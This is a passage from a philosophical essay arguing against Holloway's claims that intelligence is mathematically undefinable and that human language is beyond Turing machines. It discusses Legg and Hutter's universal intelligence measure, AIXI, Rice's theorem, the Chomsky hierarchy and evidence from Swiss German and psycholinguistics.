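Randomness of this kind is undefinable, but only in the language of arithmetic. A richer language that can also express which formulas of arithmetic are true can define it in a sentence, although tests described in the richer language then raise the same problem. The proof also relies on the requirement that a random sequence escape every description the language can give. Holloway would need to show that intelligence meets the same requirement, and he offers no argument for this.

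## Whether intelligence can be defined formally

Holloway's only argument that intelligence has no mathematical definition is that intelligence resembles randomness. The computer scientists Legg and Hutter (2007) made the same comparison in *Universal Intelligence*, twelve years before his essay, and drew the opposite conclusion. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one without any significant pattern, even though nobody can check a sequence for every possible pattern. If they defined randomness by a fixed list of tests, someone could construct a regular sequence that passed them all. Legg and Hutter thought researchers should likewise define intelligence as exactly as they can and accept that practical tests will only approximate the definition.

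Their own definition uses K, the quantity whose uncomputability led Holloway to call randomness undefinable.

### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter collected definitions of intelligence from psychologists and computer scientists and looked for what they had in common. They settled on "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", which they turned into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

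Υ (the Greek letter upsilon) is the agent's score. The other symbols have these meanings:

- π is the agent. At each step it receives an observation and a reward, and chooses an action on the basis of everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, such as a game or a puzzle. It gives the probability of each observation and reward, given what has happened so far.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to earn in that environment. Legg and Hutter consider only environments that never pay out more than 1 in total, so V lies between 0 and 1.
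- K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. Each extra bit in the program halves it.
- Σ means that we add up the results for all the environments of this kind that a program can describe.

In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show, and wins a dollar if it is right. With fair coins the best policy is always to guess one head, which wins half the time. If the coins are biased, a good agent will notice after a while and change its guess. The environment can involve chance because the program that defines it only has to calculate the probabilities.

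There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simple ones because they think an intelligent agent prefers simple explanations. When an intelligence test asks for the next number after 2, 4, 6, 8, the correct answer is 10. But the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces 2, 4, 6 and 8, followed by 58. People choose 10 because the rule behind it is simpler. Because Υ weights environments unequally, it also avoids an objection based on the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that all methods of solving problems do equally well on average if every possible problem counts equally.

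Legg and Hutter checked that the formula ranks some simple agents sensibly. Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, scores very low because chess is only one environment and a fairly complicated one. A simple learner that records which action has brought the most reward after each observation scores higher because it can pick up some regularities in a great many environments. But it fails at a game that rewards it for doing the opposite of what it did last time, because it does not record its last action. An agent with a longer memory can win that game, but it must also plan ahead to do well at a game where climbing a slide brings no reward and sliding down brings a lot. Legg and Hutter did not know how well people would score, since much of the human brain is specialised for processing information from the human senses.

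### The agent with the highest score

Hutter had already described the agent with the highest possible score, which he called AIXI. Before each action, AIXI considers every environment that a program can describe, giving more weight to those that are simple and fit what has happened so far. It then calculates the expected total reward for each possible course of action and takes the action with the highest. No program can do this exactly, because no program can compute K.

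Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, investigated how far AIXI is from being computable. A quantity is *limit computable* if a program can approach it by repeatedly revising an estimate, although nobody may know how close the estimate is at any stage. K is one example. A machine with an oracle for the halting problem can compute any limit computable quantity. Leike and Hutter thought an ideal agent should at least be limit computable, because otherwise it could not guide practical research.

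AIXI as Hutter first defined it, with an unlimited future, does not meet the standard. One difficulty is that AIXI can take either of two actions when their values are exactly equal, but a program that has only estimates can never be sure whether the values are equal or differ by a tiny amount. The other is that the original formula assumes the agent survives for ever. Leike and Hutter avoided the first problem by accepting any action whose value is close enough to the best, and the second by rewriting the formula. Their agent is limit computable but still not computable, so in Holloway's ranking it would be an oracle machine.

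Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, also proved that programs can come as close as one likes to the score of any agent, including AIXI. A program can store what AIXI would do for the first thousand or million steps and then do anything, because rewards in the distant future count for very little. The fact that the most intelligent agents are beyond any Turing machine therefore gives Holloway less support than it might seem to.

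Legg and Hutter remarked that if feasible machines had an upper limit on Υ, and people exceeded it, this would prove that people have "some incomputable element". The later theorem shows that programs of unlimited size have no such limit below AIXI's score. If feasible machines did have a limit, people who exceeded it might be running a program too large or too slow for those machines.

### How the score depends on an arbitrary choice

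Υ depends on the choice of universal machine because K does. The following example has two agents, A and B, and only three environments.

| Environment | K | Weight | A earns | B earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5 | 1/32 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Second | 8 | 1/256 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Third | 12 | 1/4096 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

A's score is 0.9/32 + 0.2/256 + 0.1/4096, which is about 0.029. B's is 0.5/32 + 0.9/256 + 0.9/4096, or about 0.019. A scores higher even though B does better in two of the three environments, because the first environment has eight times the weight of the second.

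On another universal machine, the first environment might need 8 bits and the second 5. A's score would then be about 0.010 and B's about 0.030, so B would count as more intelligent even though the agents and environments are the same.

Υ uses K as an exponent, so a difference of a few bits matters, even though it hardly affects the complexity of a very long string. A 3-bit difference changes a weight by a factor of 8, and a 100-bit difference changes it by a factor of about 10³⁰. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that changing the machine could change which of two agents is more intelligent.

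Leike and Hutter showed how strongly the choice of universal machine can affect the scores. Suppose that AIXI, built with one universal machine, would begin by taking a certain action. An environment could give no reward, ever, to any agent that begins with that action, and the maximum reward forever to every other agent. A program can describe this environment, so some universal machine gives it 99.9% of the weight. If we use that machine to calculate the scores, this AIXI gets at most 0.001, and every agent that begins differently gets at least 0.999. Leike and Hutter could use a similar method to raise any program almost to the top of the ranking, even one that does nothing. They concluded that this measure of intelligence is "entirely subjective".

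One could try to allow only natural universal machines, but nobody has found a good definition of "natural". Markus Müller imagined machines that randomly switch to imitating one another, with shorter interpreters more likely, and looked for the machines that would come up most often in the long run. This failed because the probabilities never converge. Another idea is to accept only machines that can imitate a reference machine, and be imitated by it, using short interpreters, but then someone must choose the reference machine. Legg and Hutter expected that switching between simple machines would make little difference to the ranking of highly intelligent agents, but didn't prove it.

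The objection is serious for anyone who wants Υ to be the one correct measure of intelligence. Randomness doesn't have this problem, because the same infinite sequences are Martin-Löf random whichever universal machine we choose. But once we choose a machine, every agent has an exact score. Speed is mathematically definable even though it also depends on a choice, namely what we measure it against. A passenger walking towards the back of a moving train is faster than a seated passenger relative to the train but slower relative to the ground.

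### Rival definitions

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, a software engineer and AI researcher, defined intelligence differently, as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. He argued that skill by itself is poor evidence of intelligence because engineers can produce it by building knowledge into a system or by giving it almost unlimited practice. His formula therefore accounts for how much built-in knowledge and experience the system needed, and how different the new tasks were from those it had practised. If one player reaches a certain standard at chess after a hundred games and another after ten million, the first is more intelligent by this definition, other things being equal. Chollet also designed the ARC puzzles to test this efficiency. His formula uses K as well, so no program can compute it exactly either.

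Legg and Hutter's formula rewards an agent for learning quickly from experience, but they deliberately left limits on computing resources out of the definition. They argued that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call the rat more intelligent than the person just because its brain was smaller.

In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and colleagues defined artificial general intelligence as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They grouped abilities from a standard psychological theory of human intelligence into ten areas, including mathematics, reasoning about new problems, working memory, vision and speed. Each area is worth 10% of the total. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored about 57%. Both scored zero for storing new long-term memories. The equal weights are a choice, as is the universal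 machine in Υ, and different weights could change the order of two systems with different strengths.

Other researchers doubt that general intelligence needs an exact definition. In a 2026 commentary in *Nature*, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued that today's AI systems already have general intelligence. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, quotes their view that there is "no 'bright line' test for its presence" and that any exact threshold would be arbitrary. They think people can still recognise clear cases, such as that humans have general intelligence and a pocket calculator doesn't, even though it is far better at arithmetic.

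Chen and his co-authors reject Chollet's emphasis on efficiency. They say a chess master who took ten years to reach that level is as good a player as one who took a single year. They also deny that general intelligence requires an agent to set its own goals, and compare language models to the oracle at Delphi, which answered only when asked. In the comments on the post, Will Conner replied that this hardly addresses the view that a generally intelligent system must be able to form new goals in unfamiliar situations. Daniel Story found the commentary inconsistent because it first defines general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, but later dismisses the demand for a body as a bias in favour of humans.

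These disagreements are about which abilities the word "intelligence" should cover. Legg and Hutter ask whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult. The child may learn faster, and so might be more intelligent by Chollet's definition, but the adult can do far more and would be much more intelligent by Hendrycks's. Both answers are reasonable because the everyday word covers both learning and ability. Scientists once had a similar problem with "heat". A cup of boiling water is hotter than a warm bath, but the bath gives out more heat as it cools. Physicists replaced the vague idea with two exact ones, temperature and heat energy, without having to decide which was the word's true meaning.

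A better argument for undefinability is that every exact definition seems to have counterexamples. Legg and Hutter mention a program that scored respectably on IQ tests but would have been nearly useless for anything else. Someone could probably satisfy Hendrycks's list with a collection of separate tricks too, and a table of stored actions can achieve a high Υ. Perhaps people will always find a system that satisfies any exact definition but does not seem intelligent.

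The claim that intelligence is mathematically undefinable is so far only a prediction based on past failures to define it. Only one kind of randomness is provably undefinable in arithmetic, because a random sequence of that kind has to escape every description. There is no reason to think an intelligent agent has to do so. A person would still be intelligent if psychologists found an exact description of how she thinks.

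### The Turing test and the Lovelace test

Holloway's examples for step 1, that tests can only rule intelligence out, are the Turing test and the Lovelace test.

Turing described his test in 1950. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and has to say which is which. Turing wanted the test to replace the question "Can machines think?", which he considered too vague. In a comment on the Daily Nous post, the philosopher Kenny Easwaran notes that the word "intelligence" occurs only once in Turing's paper after the title.

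In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, of the University of California, San Diego, reported an experiment that followed Turing's design. Each judge chatted with a person and a program at the same time for five minutes, then decided which was the person. When the researchers told GPT-4.5 to play a particular kind of character, judges picked it as the human 73% of the time. Without those instructions, they picked it only 36% of the time. They picked Eliza, Holloway's example of a program that fails, 23% of the time.

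A critic could reasonably deny that this result proves GPT-4.5 is intelligent. Many of the judges spent their five minutes on small talk, and the large effect of the instructions suggests that manner mattered a great deal. Legg and Hutter list similar complaints about the test, made before 2007. A machine has to hide its skill at arithmetic and fake typing errors, so the test measures how human it seems more than how intelligent it is.

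Failing a Turing test doesn't rule out intelligence either. In one early contest, a judge took a woman for a computer because "no human being would have that amount of knowledge about Shakespeare". An intelligent visitor from another planet would probably fail too. The test therefore has no equivalent of the short program that proves a string is not random by generating it.

Selmer Bringsjord, Paul Bello and David Ferrucci proposed the Lovelace test in 2001 because they thought a machine could pass Turing's test by trickery. They named it after Ada Lovelace, who wrote in 1843 that Charles Babbage's planned computing engine could not originate anything. A machine passes if it meets three conditions:

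- It produces something, such as a story.
- It does so by a process that it can repeat, and not because of a hardware fault.
- Its designer, or someone with the designer's knowledge and resources, cannot explain how it did so.

Holloway's objection about the fair coin doesn't quite apply to the original test, which is about explanation rather than prediction. People can explain why coins land as they do even though they can't predict how a coin will land.

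A different weakness of the test is that its result depends on what the designer knows. A program could pass and later fail without changing, because its designer had studied the code in the meantime. The engineers who train large language models can explain the training and the arithmetic, but not yet in detail how billions of numbers lead to a particular sentence. Whether such a model passes therefore depends on how detailed the explanation has to be. If neuroscientists one day explained how a novelist's brain produced a novel, the novelist would fail the test without becoming any less intelligent.

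### What success can prove

Tests are therefore less able to show that something lacks intelligence than Holloway thinks, and they may be better able to show that something has it. If universal intelligence is the right definition, evidence about intelligence works in the opposite way from evidence about randomness.

Υ is a sum of terms that are never negative, so good results in one environment guarantee a minimum score. Suppose that an agent earns 0.9 in an environment that a program of 5 bits describes. Its Υ is then at least 0.9/32, or about 0.028. Poor results elsewhere cannot reduce this figure, and if someone found a shorter program for the environment, the figure would go up. If we count an agent as intelligent when its Υ exceeds some threshold, success in enough environments can prove that it is. (When an environment involves chance, a tester who can only watch the agent must settle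 for a high probability.)

Proving that an agent's score is below a threshold is much harder, because the agent may do well in environments that nobody has tried, or in environments that have shorter programs than anyone has found. The question "Does this program's Υ exceed the threshold?" is therefore semi-decidable, meaning that a search can confirm a yes but not always a no. With strings, a search can confirm *non*-randomness.

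Many philosophers would deny that good performance proves intelligence, however it is scored. Ned Block's example was a machine that passes the Turing test by looking up every reply in an enormous table. Legg and Hutter reply that if a machine can solve a huge range of problems, it makes no difference whether it uses a clever algorithm or an absurdly large table.

The philosopher Tim Maudlin used Block's example against Chen and his co-authors in the comments on the Daily Nous post. They had argued that people judge each other's intelligence by behaviour and conversation, so it is unfair to demand more of a machine. Maudlin answered that when we judge a person, we also know that the person has a human brain. He said that a shopper can usually tell at a glance that an apple is real, but that a glance would not be enough if we knew that a large team had been working to make convincing fakes.

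Maudlin's point is good, but it does not support step 1. He regards the move from behaviour to intelligence as an inference to the best explanation, which must take account of everything we know, including how a machine works. Such an inference can favour intelligence as well as count against it, and it can justify a firm belief without proof, as when we conclude that other people are intelligent. Holloway himself thinks a positive test is possible, since he proposes one in step 3.

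### Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem, which Henry Rice published in 1953, limits how far a tester could avoid these difficulties by reading a program's code. It applies to any property that depends only on what a program outputs for each input. If some programs have the property and others lack it, no program can decide correctly in every case which ones have it.

To see how the theorem would apply to intelligence, suppose that intelligence depends only on a program's outputs, and that a program T can read the text of any program and tell whether it is intelligent. A program that runs for ever without any output is presumably not intelligent. Let g be a program that is. Now take any program p and any input x, and write a new program r that does the following with every question it receives:

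- It runs p on x and ignores the result.
- If p halts, r answers the question exactly as g would.

If p halts on x, then r has the same outputs as g, so r is intelligent. If p runs forever, r never answers anything, so r is not intelligent. We could therefore find out whether any program halts by running T on the matching program r. No program can solve the halting problem, so T cannot exist.

This would not make intelligence undefinable. The same proof shows that no program can pick out all the programs that double their input, yet doubling has a precise definition, f(n) = 2n. The theorem also doesn't prevent anyone from showing that a particular program doubles its input.

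In 2021 Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues concluded that no program can decide whether an arbitrary machine is intelligent. Fox argues this was a mistake because Rice's theorem does not apply to properties that depend on how a program works. For example, a program can easily decide whether a Turing machine has exactly ten states, although two machines with the same outputs may have different numbers of states.

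Fox suspects that intelligence is this kind of property, because it depends partly on speed. He says that if ChatGPT had needed a year to reply to each question, people would have thought it less intelligent, however impressive its replies were.

If speed matters, the proof above no longer works. Suppose p takes a billion years to halt. Then r eventually gives the same answers as g, but far too late to count as intelligent. T could correctly classify r as not intelligent, and we would still not know whether p ever halts.

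Some definitions that include a time limit are easy to check. For example, we could call a program intelligent if it correctly answers at least 900 of a fixed list of 1,000 questions, with an hour for each. We can find out whether a program meets this definition by running it for up to 1,000 hours. It is a bad definition, since a program could store the answers, but it is exact and decidable.

Fox thinks nobody can say whether intelligence is decidable until people agree on an exact definition of it. Even a property that depends on how a program works can be undecidable, such as both having a given number of states and halting on every input. Universal intelligence depends only on an agent's actions, so Rice's theorem applies to whether a program's Υ exceeds a threshold, provided that some programs exceed it and others do not.

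### What a definition leaves open

Suppose that Holloway is right and nobody will ever find a satisfactory definition of intelligence. As with Turing's vegetables, it would not follow that intelligence is non-physical. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein considered what all games have in common. Many games have winners and losers, but a child who throws a ball against a wall and catches it neither wins nor loses. Nor do all games have opponents, since patience is played alone. Wittgenstein found no single feature that all games share and that explains why we call them games, only overlapping similarities like those between members of a family. Yet every match of football or chess that anyone has played was a physical event, even though he could not find a feature that defines games.

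Biologists have the same difficulty with "life". A definition that requires the ability to reproduce excludes mules, while one that requires only growth and taking in fuel may include fire. Viruses copy themselves, but only inside the cells of other organisms, and biologists disagree about whether they are alive. Nobody has found a definition that satisfies everyone, yet oak trees and bacteria consist of the same kinds of atoms as rocks and water.

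An exact definition of intelligence would not show that intelligence is physical. Similarly, a definition of life would tell us which things are alive, but biologists had to examine living things to find out what they are made of. Legg and Hutter place no restrictions on what goes on inside an agent, which could be a program, an uncomputable function or a person pressing buttons. If a non-physical soul could choose an agent's actions, their formula could be used to score it too.

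## Whether human language is beyond Turing machines

To argue that the mind is non-physical, Holloway needs evidence that people can do something no Turing machine can, and in 2019 he looked for it in language. Step 3 of his argument ranks a process by the languages it can recognise, and step 4 ranks human language above everything a Turing machine can recognise. Descartes also relied on language, but he was thinking of conversation, while Holloway means only the ability to spot badly formed text.

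### The Chomsky hierarchy

In the 1950s the linguist Noam Chomsky began to classify languages by the kind of rules needed to produce them. In this theory a language is any set of finite strings of symbols, and a grammar is a list of rules that produces exactly those strings. In *Do Humans Use Push-Down Stacks When Learning or Producing Center-Embedded Sequences?*, Ferrigno, Cheyette and Carey (2025) pair each of Chomsky's four classes of language with a kind of machine. The machines differ in how much of a string they can store as they read it.

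| Languages | Machine | Memory | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | finite automaton | a fixed number of states | ab, abab, ababab… |
| Context-free | pushdown automaton | a stack that it can read only from the top | ab, aabb, aaabbb… |
| Context-sensitive | linear bounded automaton | a tape limited by the length of the string | abc, aabbcc, aaabbbccc… |
| Unrestricted | Turing machine | an unlimited tape | the texts of all programs that halt |

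English contains patterns like ababab. *One model for the learning of language* gives the example of "two boats, three accordions, and six babies", where each number (a) must be followed by a noun (b). A finite automaton can check this with two states, one for when the next symbol must be an a and one for when it must be a b.

A finite automaton cannot check whether a string has the form aⁿbⁿ, which means n a's followed by n b's. An automaton with ten states must be in the same state after two different numbers of a's between 0 and 10. If the same number of b's then follows in both cases, it gives both strings the same answer, even when only one has equal numbers of a's and b's. A pushdown automaton can check the form by adding a counter to its stack for each a and removing one for each b. But this empties the stack, leaving no record for checking the c's in aⁿbⁿcⁿ. A linear bounded automaton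 can check those too by going back and forth over the string, crossing off one a, one b and one c each time.

To *recognise* a language, a machine must accept every string that belongs to it and no others. It may reject a string by running for ever, so the languages that Turing machines recognise are the semi-decidable ones, such as the set of all programs that halt. The set of all programs that never halt is outside the hierarchy.

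In his Mind Matters essay, Holloway omits regular languages from the hierarchy and puts context-free languages at the bottom. He says that the simplest machines can recognise them, but a finite automaton cannot recognise even the simple context-free language aⁿbⁿ. He also takes the names literally, saying that one can understand the terms of a context-free language in isolation, while understanding a "contextual" language such as English requires a holistic grasp of the surrounding context.

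Öttl, Jäger and Kaup (2015), in *Does Formal Complexity Reflect Cognitive Complexity?*, warn against taking the names "context-free" and "context-sensitive" at face value. The names describe rules for replacing symbols, which have nothing to do with meaning. For example, the rules S → ab and S → aSb produce ab, aabb, aaabbb and so on. They are context-free because they allow S to be replaced whatever symbols are next to it. A context-sensitive rule might allow the replacement only after a particular symbol.

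Correcting these mistakes does not undermine the ranking in step 3, since oracle machines can outrank Turing machines. But because understanding human language takes so much context, the mistakes make it seem obvious that language belongs near the top.

Holloway's test is harder to apply than he suggests. Any finite list of strings is a regular language, because an automaton can have a separate chain of states for each string. After a million sentences, an examiner could not tell from the answers alone whether the candidate was an oracle machine or a finite automaton with a very long list. The test gives a positive result only if the examiner already knows how the candidate would handle infinitely many sentences.

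### Slow, undecidable and unrecognisable

Holloway supports step 4 partly by saying that some language tasks become exponentially harder as they grow. If a task takes 2ⁿ steps for n words, it takes about a thousand steps for 10 words and about 10¹⁸ for 60. No real computer could finish much longer cases, but a Turing machine has unlimited time, so it can still finish them.

How long a task takes also depends on the method. There are about 1.8 billion ways to group the words of a 20-word sentence into nested pairs, and a program that tried them all would be slow. The standard CYK algorithm for context-free grammars instead works out which stretches of the sentence form phrases. It starts with single words and builds each longer stretch from two shorter ones it has already analyzed. For 20 words, it considers only 1,330 ways of cutting a stretch in two, in total.

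Holloway also says that recognising a language in general requires solving the halting problem. This is true of unrestricted grammars as a class. Their rules can imitate any Turing machine, so for each machine there is a grammar that produces a certain string exactly when the machine halts. A program that could tell whether any given grammar produces any given string would therefore solve the halting problem. The task may still be possible for a particular grammar, such as that of English. Similarly, no program can tell for every polynomial equation whether it has a whole-number solution, but x + 3 = 5 is easy to solve.

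A Turing machine can recognise any language that an unrestricted grammar generates, even an undecidable one, by listing everything the grammar can produce and accepting a string if it appears. Holloway could weaken step 4 to the claim that no Turing machine *decides* human language. That would fit his example of a proofreader, who marks the bad sentences as well as passing the good ones. He would then need to show that some human language is undecidable and that people still decide it.

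A language would support Holloway's claim if its speakers had to add one suffix to the name of a program that eventually stops and another to the name of a program that runs for ever, and they never made a mistake. No Turing machine could reliably tell their correct sentences from incorrect ones. Linguists have found no language like this. English speakers can talk about programs that run for ever, and no Turing machine can decide which of their statements are true. But "This program never stops" is grammatical whether or not it is true, and Holloway explicitly limits his test to recognising language, not understanding it.

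### Where linguists place human languages

English is not a regular language if its grammar sets no limit on how deeply clauses can be nested. Öttl and colleagues illustrate this nesting with "The cat runs", "The cat that the dogs know runs" and "The cat that the dogs that the lady owns know runs". Each noun needs its own verb, and the verbs come in the reverse order of the nouns. A finite automaton cannot keep track of unlimited nesting, but a stack is well suited to it.

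By the early 1980s, Gerald Gazdar and Geoffrey Pullum had found faults in every published argument that some human language is more complex than context-free. Shieber (1985), in *Evidence against the context-freeness of natural language*, then offered a proof about Swiss German. In that language, a subordinate clause can put all its nouns first and then all its verbs in the same order:

*mer d'chind em Hans es huus lönd hälfe aastriiche*

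Word for word, this is "we the children Hans the house let help paint", and it means "we let the children help Hans paint the house". The verb for "let" requires an accusative object, here *d'chind*, and the verb for "help" requires a dative one, here *em Hans*, so each noun has to match a particular verb later in the sentence.

Finding a complicated pattern inside a language does not show that the language itself is complicated. As Kobele, in *The linguistic relevance of MCFLs*, points out, the set of all possible strings is regular, and it contains every language. Shieber relied on a theorem that if a language is context-free, then so is any part of it that a finite automaton can pick out. He considered clauses in which *d'chind* occurs any number of times, followed by any number of *em Hans*, then any number of verbs meaning "let", then any number meaning "help", with some fixed words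 in between. A finite automaton can pick out strings of this form. Among them, the grammatical ones have as many "let" verbs as *d'chind* and as many "help" verbs as *em Hans*. If we write the four repeated items as a, b, c and d, the grammatical strings follow the pattern

aᵐbⁿcᵐdⁿ.

A pushdown automaton cannot recognise this pattern, so Swiss German is not context-free. When the c's arrive, the automaton has to compare them with the a's, but the record of the b's is on top of the stack.

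Shieber tested 62 clauses, in shuffled order, on four speakers from the Zürich area, whom he interviewed separately. The speakers agreed about nearly all the clauses, but he admitted that this was not a controlled experiment and that judgements weaken much beyond three levels of embedding. If the construction had a fixed limit, even of a hundred levels, his proof would fail. Shieber replied that the same reasoning would make every human language finite. He added that, in any case, a computer can parse the Swiss German construction in time proportional to the length of the clause.

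Aravind Joshi and colleagues proposed that human languages need grammars only slightly more powerful than context-free ones, and called such languages *mildly context-sensitive*. Such a language allows only a limited number of types of crossing dependency, like those between the Swiss German nouns and verbs. The gaps between its possible sentence lengths are limited in size, and a program can parse its sentences in polynomial time. For one standard version, Öttl and colleagues give an upper limit on parsing time proportional to n⁶ for a sentence of n words, so doubling the length multiplies the limit by 64. They report that, on current knowledge, all human languages are mildly context-sensitive.

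Kobele describes a possible exception in Yoruba, a language of Nigeria. To say that it was bad that Jimo bought a chicken, a speaker can say *rira adie ti Jimo ra adie ko da*, literally "buying chicken that Jimo buy chicken not good". The copy must match the original phrase, which can be any length. If copies could contain further copies, sentence length could double again and again, which would break the condition on growth. But Kobele notes that speakers have not accepted any sentence with one copy inside another. If they did, Yoruba would need a somewhat larger class of grammars, whose sentences a program can still parse in polynomial time.

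These results place human languages far below the limit of what Turing machines can do. Öttl and colleagues call it uncontroversial that well-studied languages need no more than context-sensitive grammars, and every context-sensitive language is decidable. A linear bounded automaton can recognise any such language. Its tape is limited, so it can run for ever only by repeating an earlier configuration, which a Turing machine simulating it can detect. Step 4 is therefore false of these languages, whether "recognise" means only accepting correct sentences or also rejecting incorrect ones.

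### A grammar that could describe too much

Chomsky's transformational grammar, the leading theory of the 1960s, was as powerful as a Turing machine. It generated an underlying structure for each sentence and then applied transformations, such as turning an active sentence into a passive one. In 1973 Stanley Peters and Robert Ritchie proved that every semi-decidable language has a transformational grammar. According to *An Elementary Proof of the Peters-Ritchie Theorem*, this result covers standard transformational grammars whose underlying structures come from context-sensitive rules.

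A construction that Kobele credits to Savitch helps to explain the result. For each string w that any Turing machine M accepts after t steps, the construction forms a padded string of t zeros, then a 1, then w. A linear bounded automaton can recognise these padded strings, because the zeros give it enough tape to imitate M for t steps. If a transformation then deletes the zeros and the 1, what remains is the language that M recognises. That language may be undecidable, because no general method can work out from w alone how many zeros there would have been.

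Many linguists concluded from the theorem that the theory was too permissive, rather than that human languages might be undecidable. Janssen et al. (1977), in *Restrictions on transformational grammars reducing the generative power*, objected that not every transformational grammar is a possible grammar of a human language, and looked for restrictions that would leave only decidable languages. *Artificial grammar learning meets formal language theory* describes how linguists gradually narrowed down the power that human language requires. By the time Stirk (1990) wrote *The Continuing Importance of Peters and Ritchie*, the stir over the theorem had largely died down.

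*Grammaire Formelle, Grammaire Générative et Grammaire* (1989) concludes more generally that nobody should expect mathematics to reveal deep properties of human language, although it is useful for studying the notation of grammars. That seems too pessimistic given Shieber's proof, which combines mathematics with facts about what speakers accept. The conclusion is fair for Peters and Ritchie's theorem, which concerns only what a notation can describe. Even if people spoke one of the undecidable languages that the notation can describe, a Turing machine could still recognise it.

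### Sentences without end

Terence Langendoen and Paul Postal came closer to establishing step 4 in *The Vastness of Natural Languages* (1984), a book that Holloway does not cite. They argued as follows:

1. No finite number limits the length of a sentence. Someone can always put "I know that" in front, so a limit of a million words, for example, would have nothing to do with grammar.
2. A rule that sentences must be finite would be equally arbitrary, so there are infinitely long sentences.
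3. For any collection of sentences, however large, there is a sentence that joins them all with "and".
4. So a language has too many sentences to form a set, and no Turing machine can generate them all.

Their example is an infinite list that starts with "Babar is happy" and makes each new sentence by putting "I know that" in front of the last one. Each selection of two or more sentences from this list can be joined with "and" to make a different sentence. By Cantor's theorem, there are more of these joined sentences than whole numbers, while a Turing machine can generate at most one string for each whole number. The resulting sentences can be joined in the same way to make a still larger collection, and this can be repeated without end.

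Lapointe (1986) objected to the appeal to simplicity in steps 2 and 3. In mathematics, a theory with fewer conditions may be better. In an empirical science, it also matters how much a theory rules out, because evidence can more easily prove a restrictive theory wrong. He argued that when no known facts settle whether infinite sentences exist, linguists should prefer the more restrictive theory, in which every sentence is finite.

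Some infinite sentences also seem to break ordinary rules. McCawley (1987) considered "The positive integers are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, …". English requires "and" before the last item in a list, but this list has no last item. A speaker would also have nowhere to put the intonation that marks the end of a sentence. McCawley accepted that one could say some of these faults are not matters of grammar, as Langendoen and Postal did with similar cases.

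The mathematician Hart (2021), in *A critique of The Vastness of Natural Languages by Langendoen and Postal*, found Langendoen and Postal's proof circular. They argue that, because nothing limits the size of sentences joined by "and", such sentences can have any number of parts, finite or infinite. But not assuming a limit does not prove that sentences of every size exist. If they did, there would already be too many to form a set, which is what the proof is supposed to establish.

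Langendoen (2010), in *Just how big are natural languages?*, conceded that the argument had not convinced many linguists. He no longer claimed that languages are too big to be sets, and suggested instead that a language contains the expressions its speakers need. He considered it an open question whether a language is finite, infinite or larger than the set of whole numbers. He agreed with Geoffrey Pullum and Barbara Scholz that nobody has proved that human languages are infinite.

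Even if the 1984 argument were sound, it would not help Holloway. Step 4 is that people recognise human language and no Turing machine does. But nobody can hear an infinitely long sentence to the end, so people don't recognise a language full of such sentences either. Langendoen and Postal accepted this, because they regarded a language as an abstract object like the numbers and not as something in the minds of its speakers. People can judge an infinite sentence from a finite description, as McCawley did with his list of integers, but a Turing machine can read a finite description too.

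### How well people recognise sentences

Holloway's claim is about what people can actually do, and their ability to recognise sentences has narrow limits. The sentence "The letter that the clerk who the bank had hired turned up yesterday" is ungrammatical because "the clerk" has no verb. Adding "lost" after "hired" repairs it. Edward Gibson and James Thomas reported in 1999 that English readers rated sentences missing a verb in this way no worse than complete ones. A simple program with a stack would detect the missing verb.

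People may not use anything like a stack. Ferrigno and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which Emmon Bach, Colin Brown and William Marslen-Wilson compared German and Dutch. The verbs in such clauses come in the reverse order of the nouns in German and in the same order in Dutch. German speakers had more trouble understanding these sentences than Dutch speakers had with equivalent ones. The Chomsky hierarchy would suggest the opposite, since the German pattern is context-free and crossing patterns like the Dutch one can require a more powerful grammar.

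Ferrigno and colleagues taught adults artificial sequences that were either nested, such as 1 2 3 3 2 1, or crossing, such as 1 2 3 1 2 3. The crossing sequences were easier to learn. The participants' errors and timing suggested that they stored a list and searched it from the beginning, even when they had to produce it backwards. Öttl and colleagues taught the two patterns to separate groups, 30 people in all, using spoken syllables. They found no difference in difficulty, and both groups learned their pattern within about an hour. These sequences have no meaning, so we may learn little from them about ordinary speech. But none of the experiments showed any sign of an ability beyond Turing machines, and people's difficulty with nested clauses is what one would expect from a device with a small memory.

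Linguists often set such limits aside, as Shieber did, because they want to describe the rules a speaker knows rather than the occasions when memory fails. Holloway could likewise say that people recognise deeply nested sentences in principle. A patient reader with pencil and paper can match up the nouns and verbs of a very long sentence. But she would be following fixed rules one step at a time, and by the Church–Turing thesis a Turing machine can do that too.

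English may not divide all strings of words into correct and incorrect ones. McCawley wrote that few linguists of Chomsky's school believed that a language is a set of sentences, though most taught it. He thought a sentence belongs to a language only relative to a context and an interpretation. If he was right, there may be no exact set for either people or machines to recognise.

### From grammar checkers to language models

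In 2019 Holloway cited the weakness of grammar checkers as practical evidence. That weakness was a limitation of the products of the time, and computers have since become much better at judging grammar. In a 2025 paper, Zhuang Qiu, Xufeng Duan and Zhenguang Cai compared ChatGPT's judgements on 148 grammatical phenomena with those of linguists. Depending on how the researchers asked, ChatGPT agreed with the linguists between 73% and 95% of the time, with an overall estimate of 89%.

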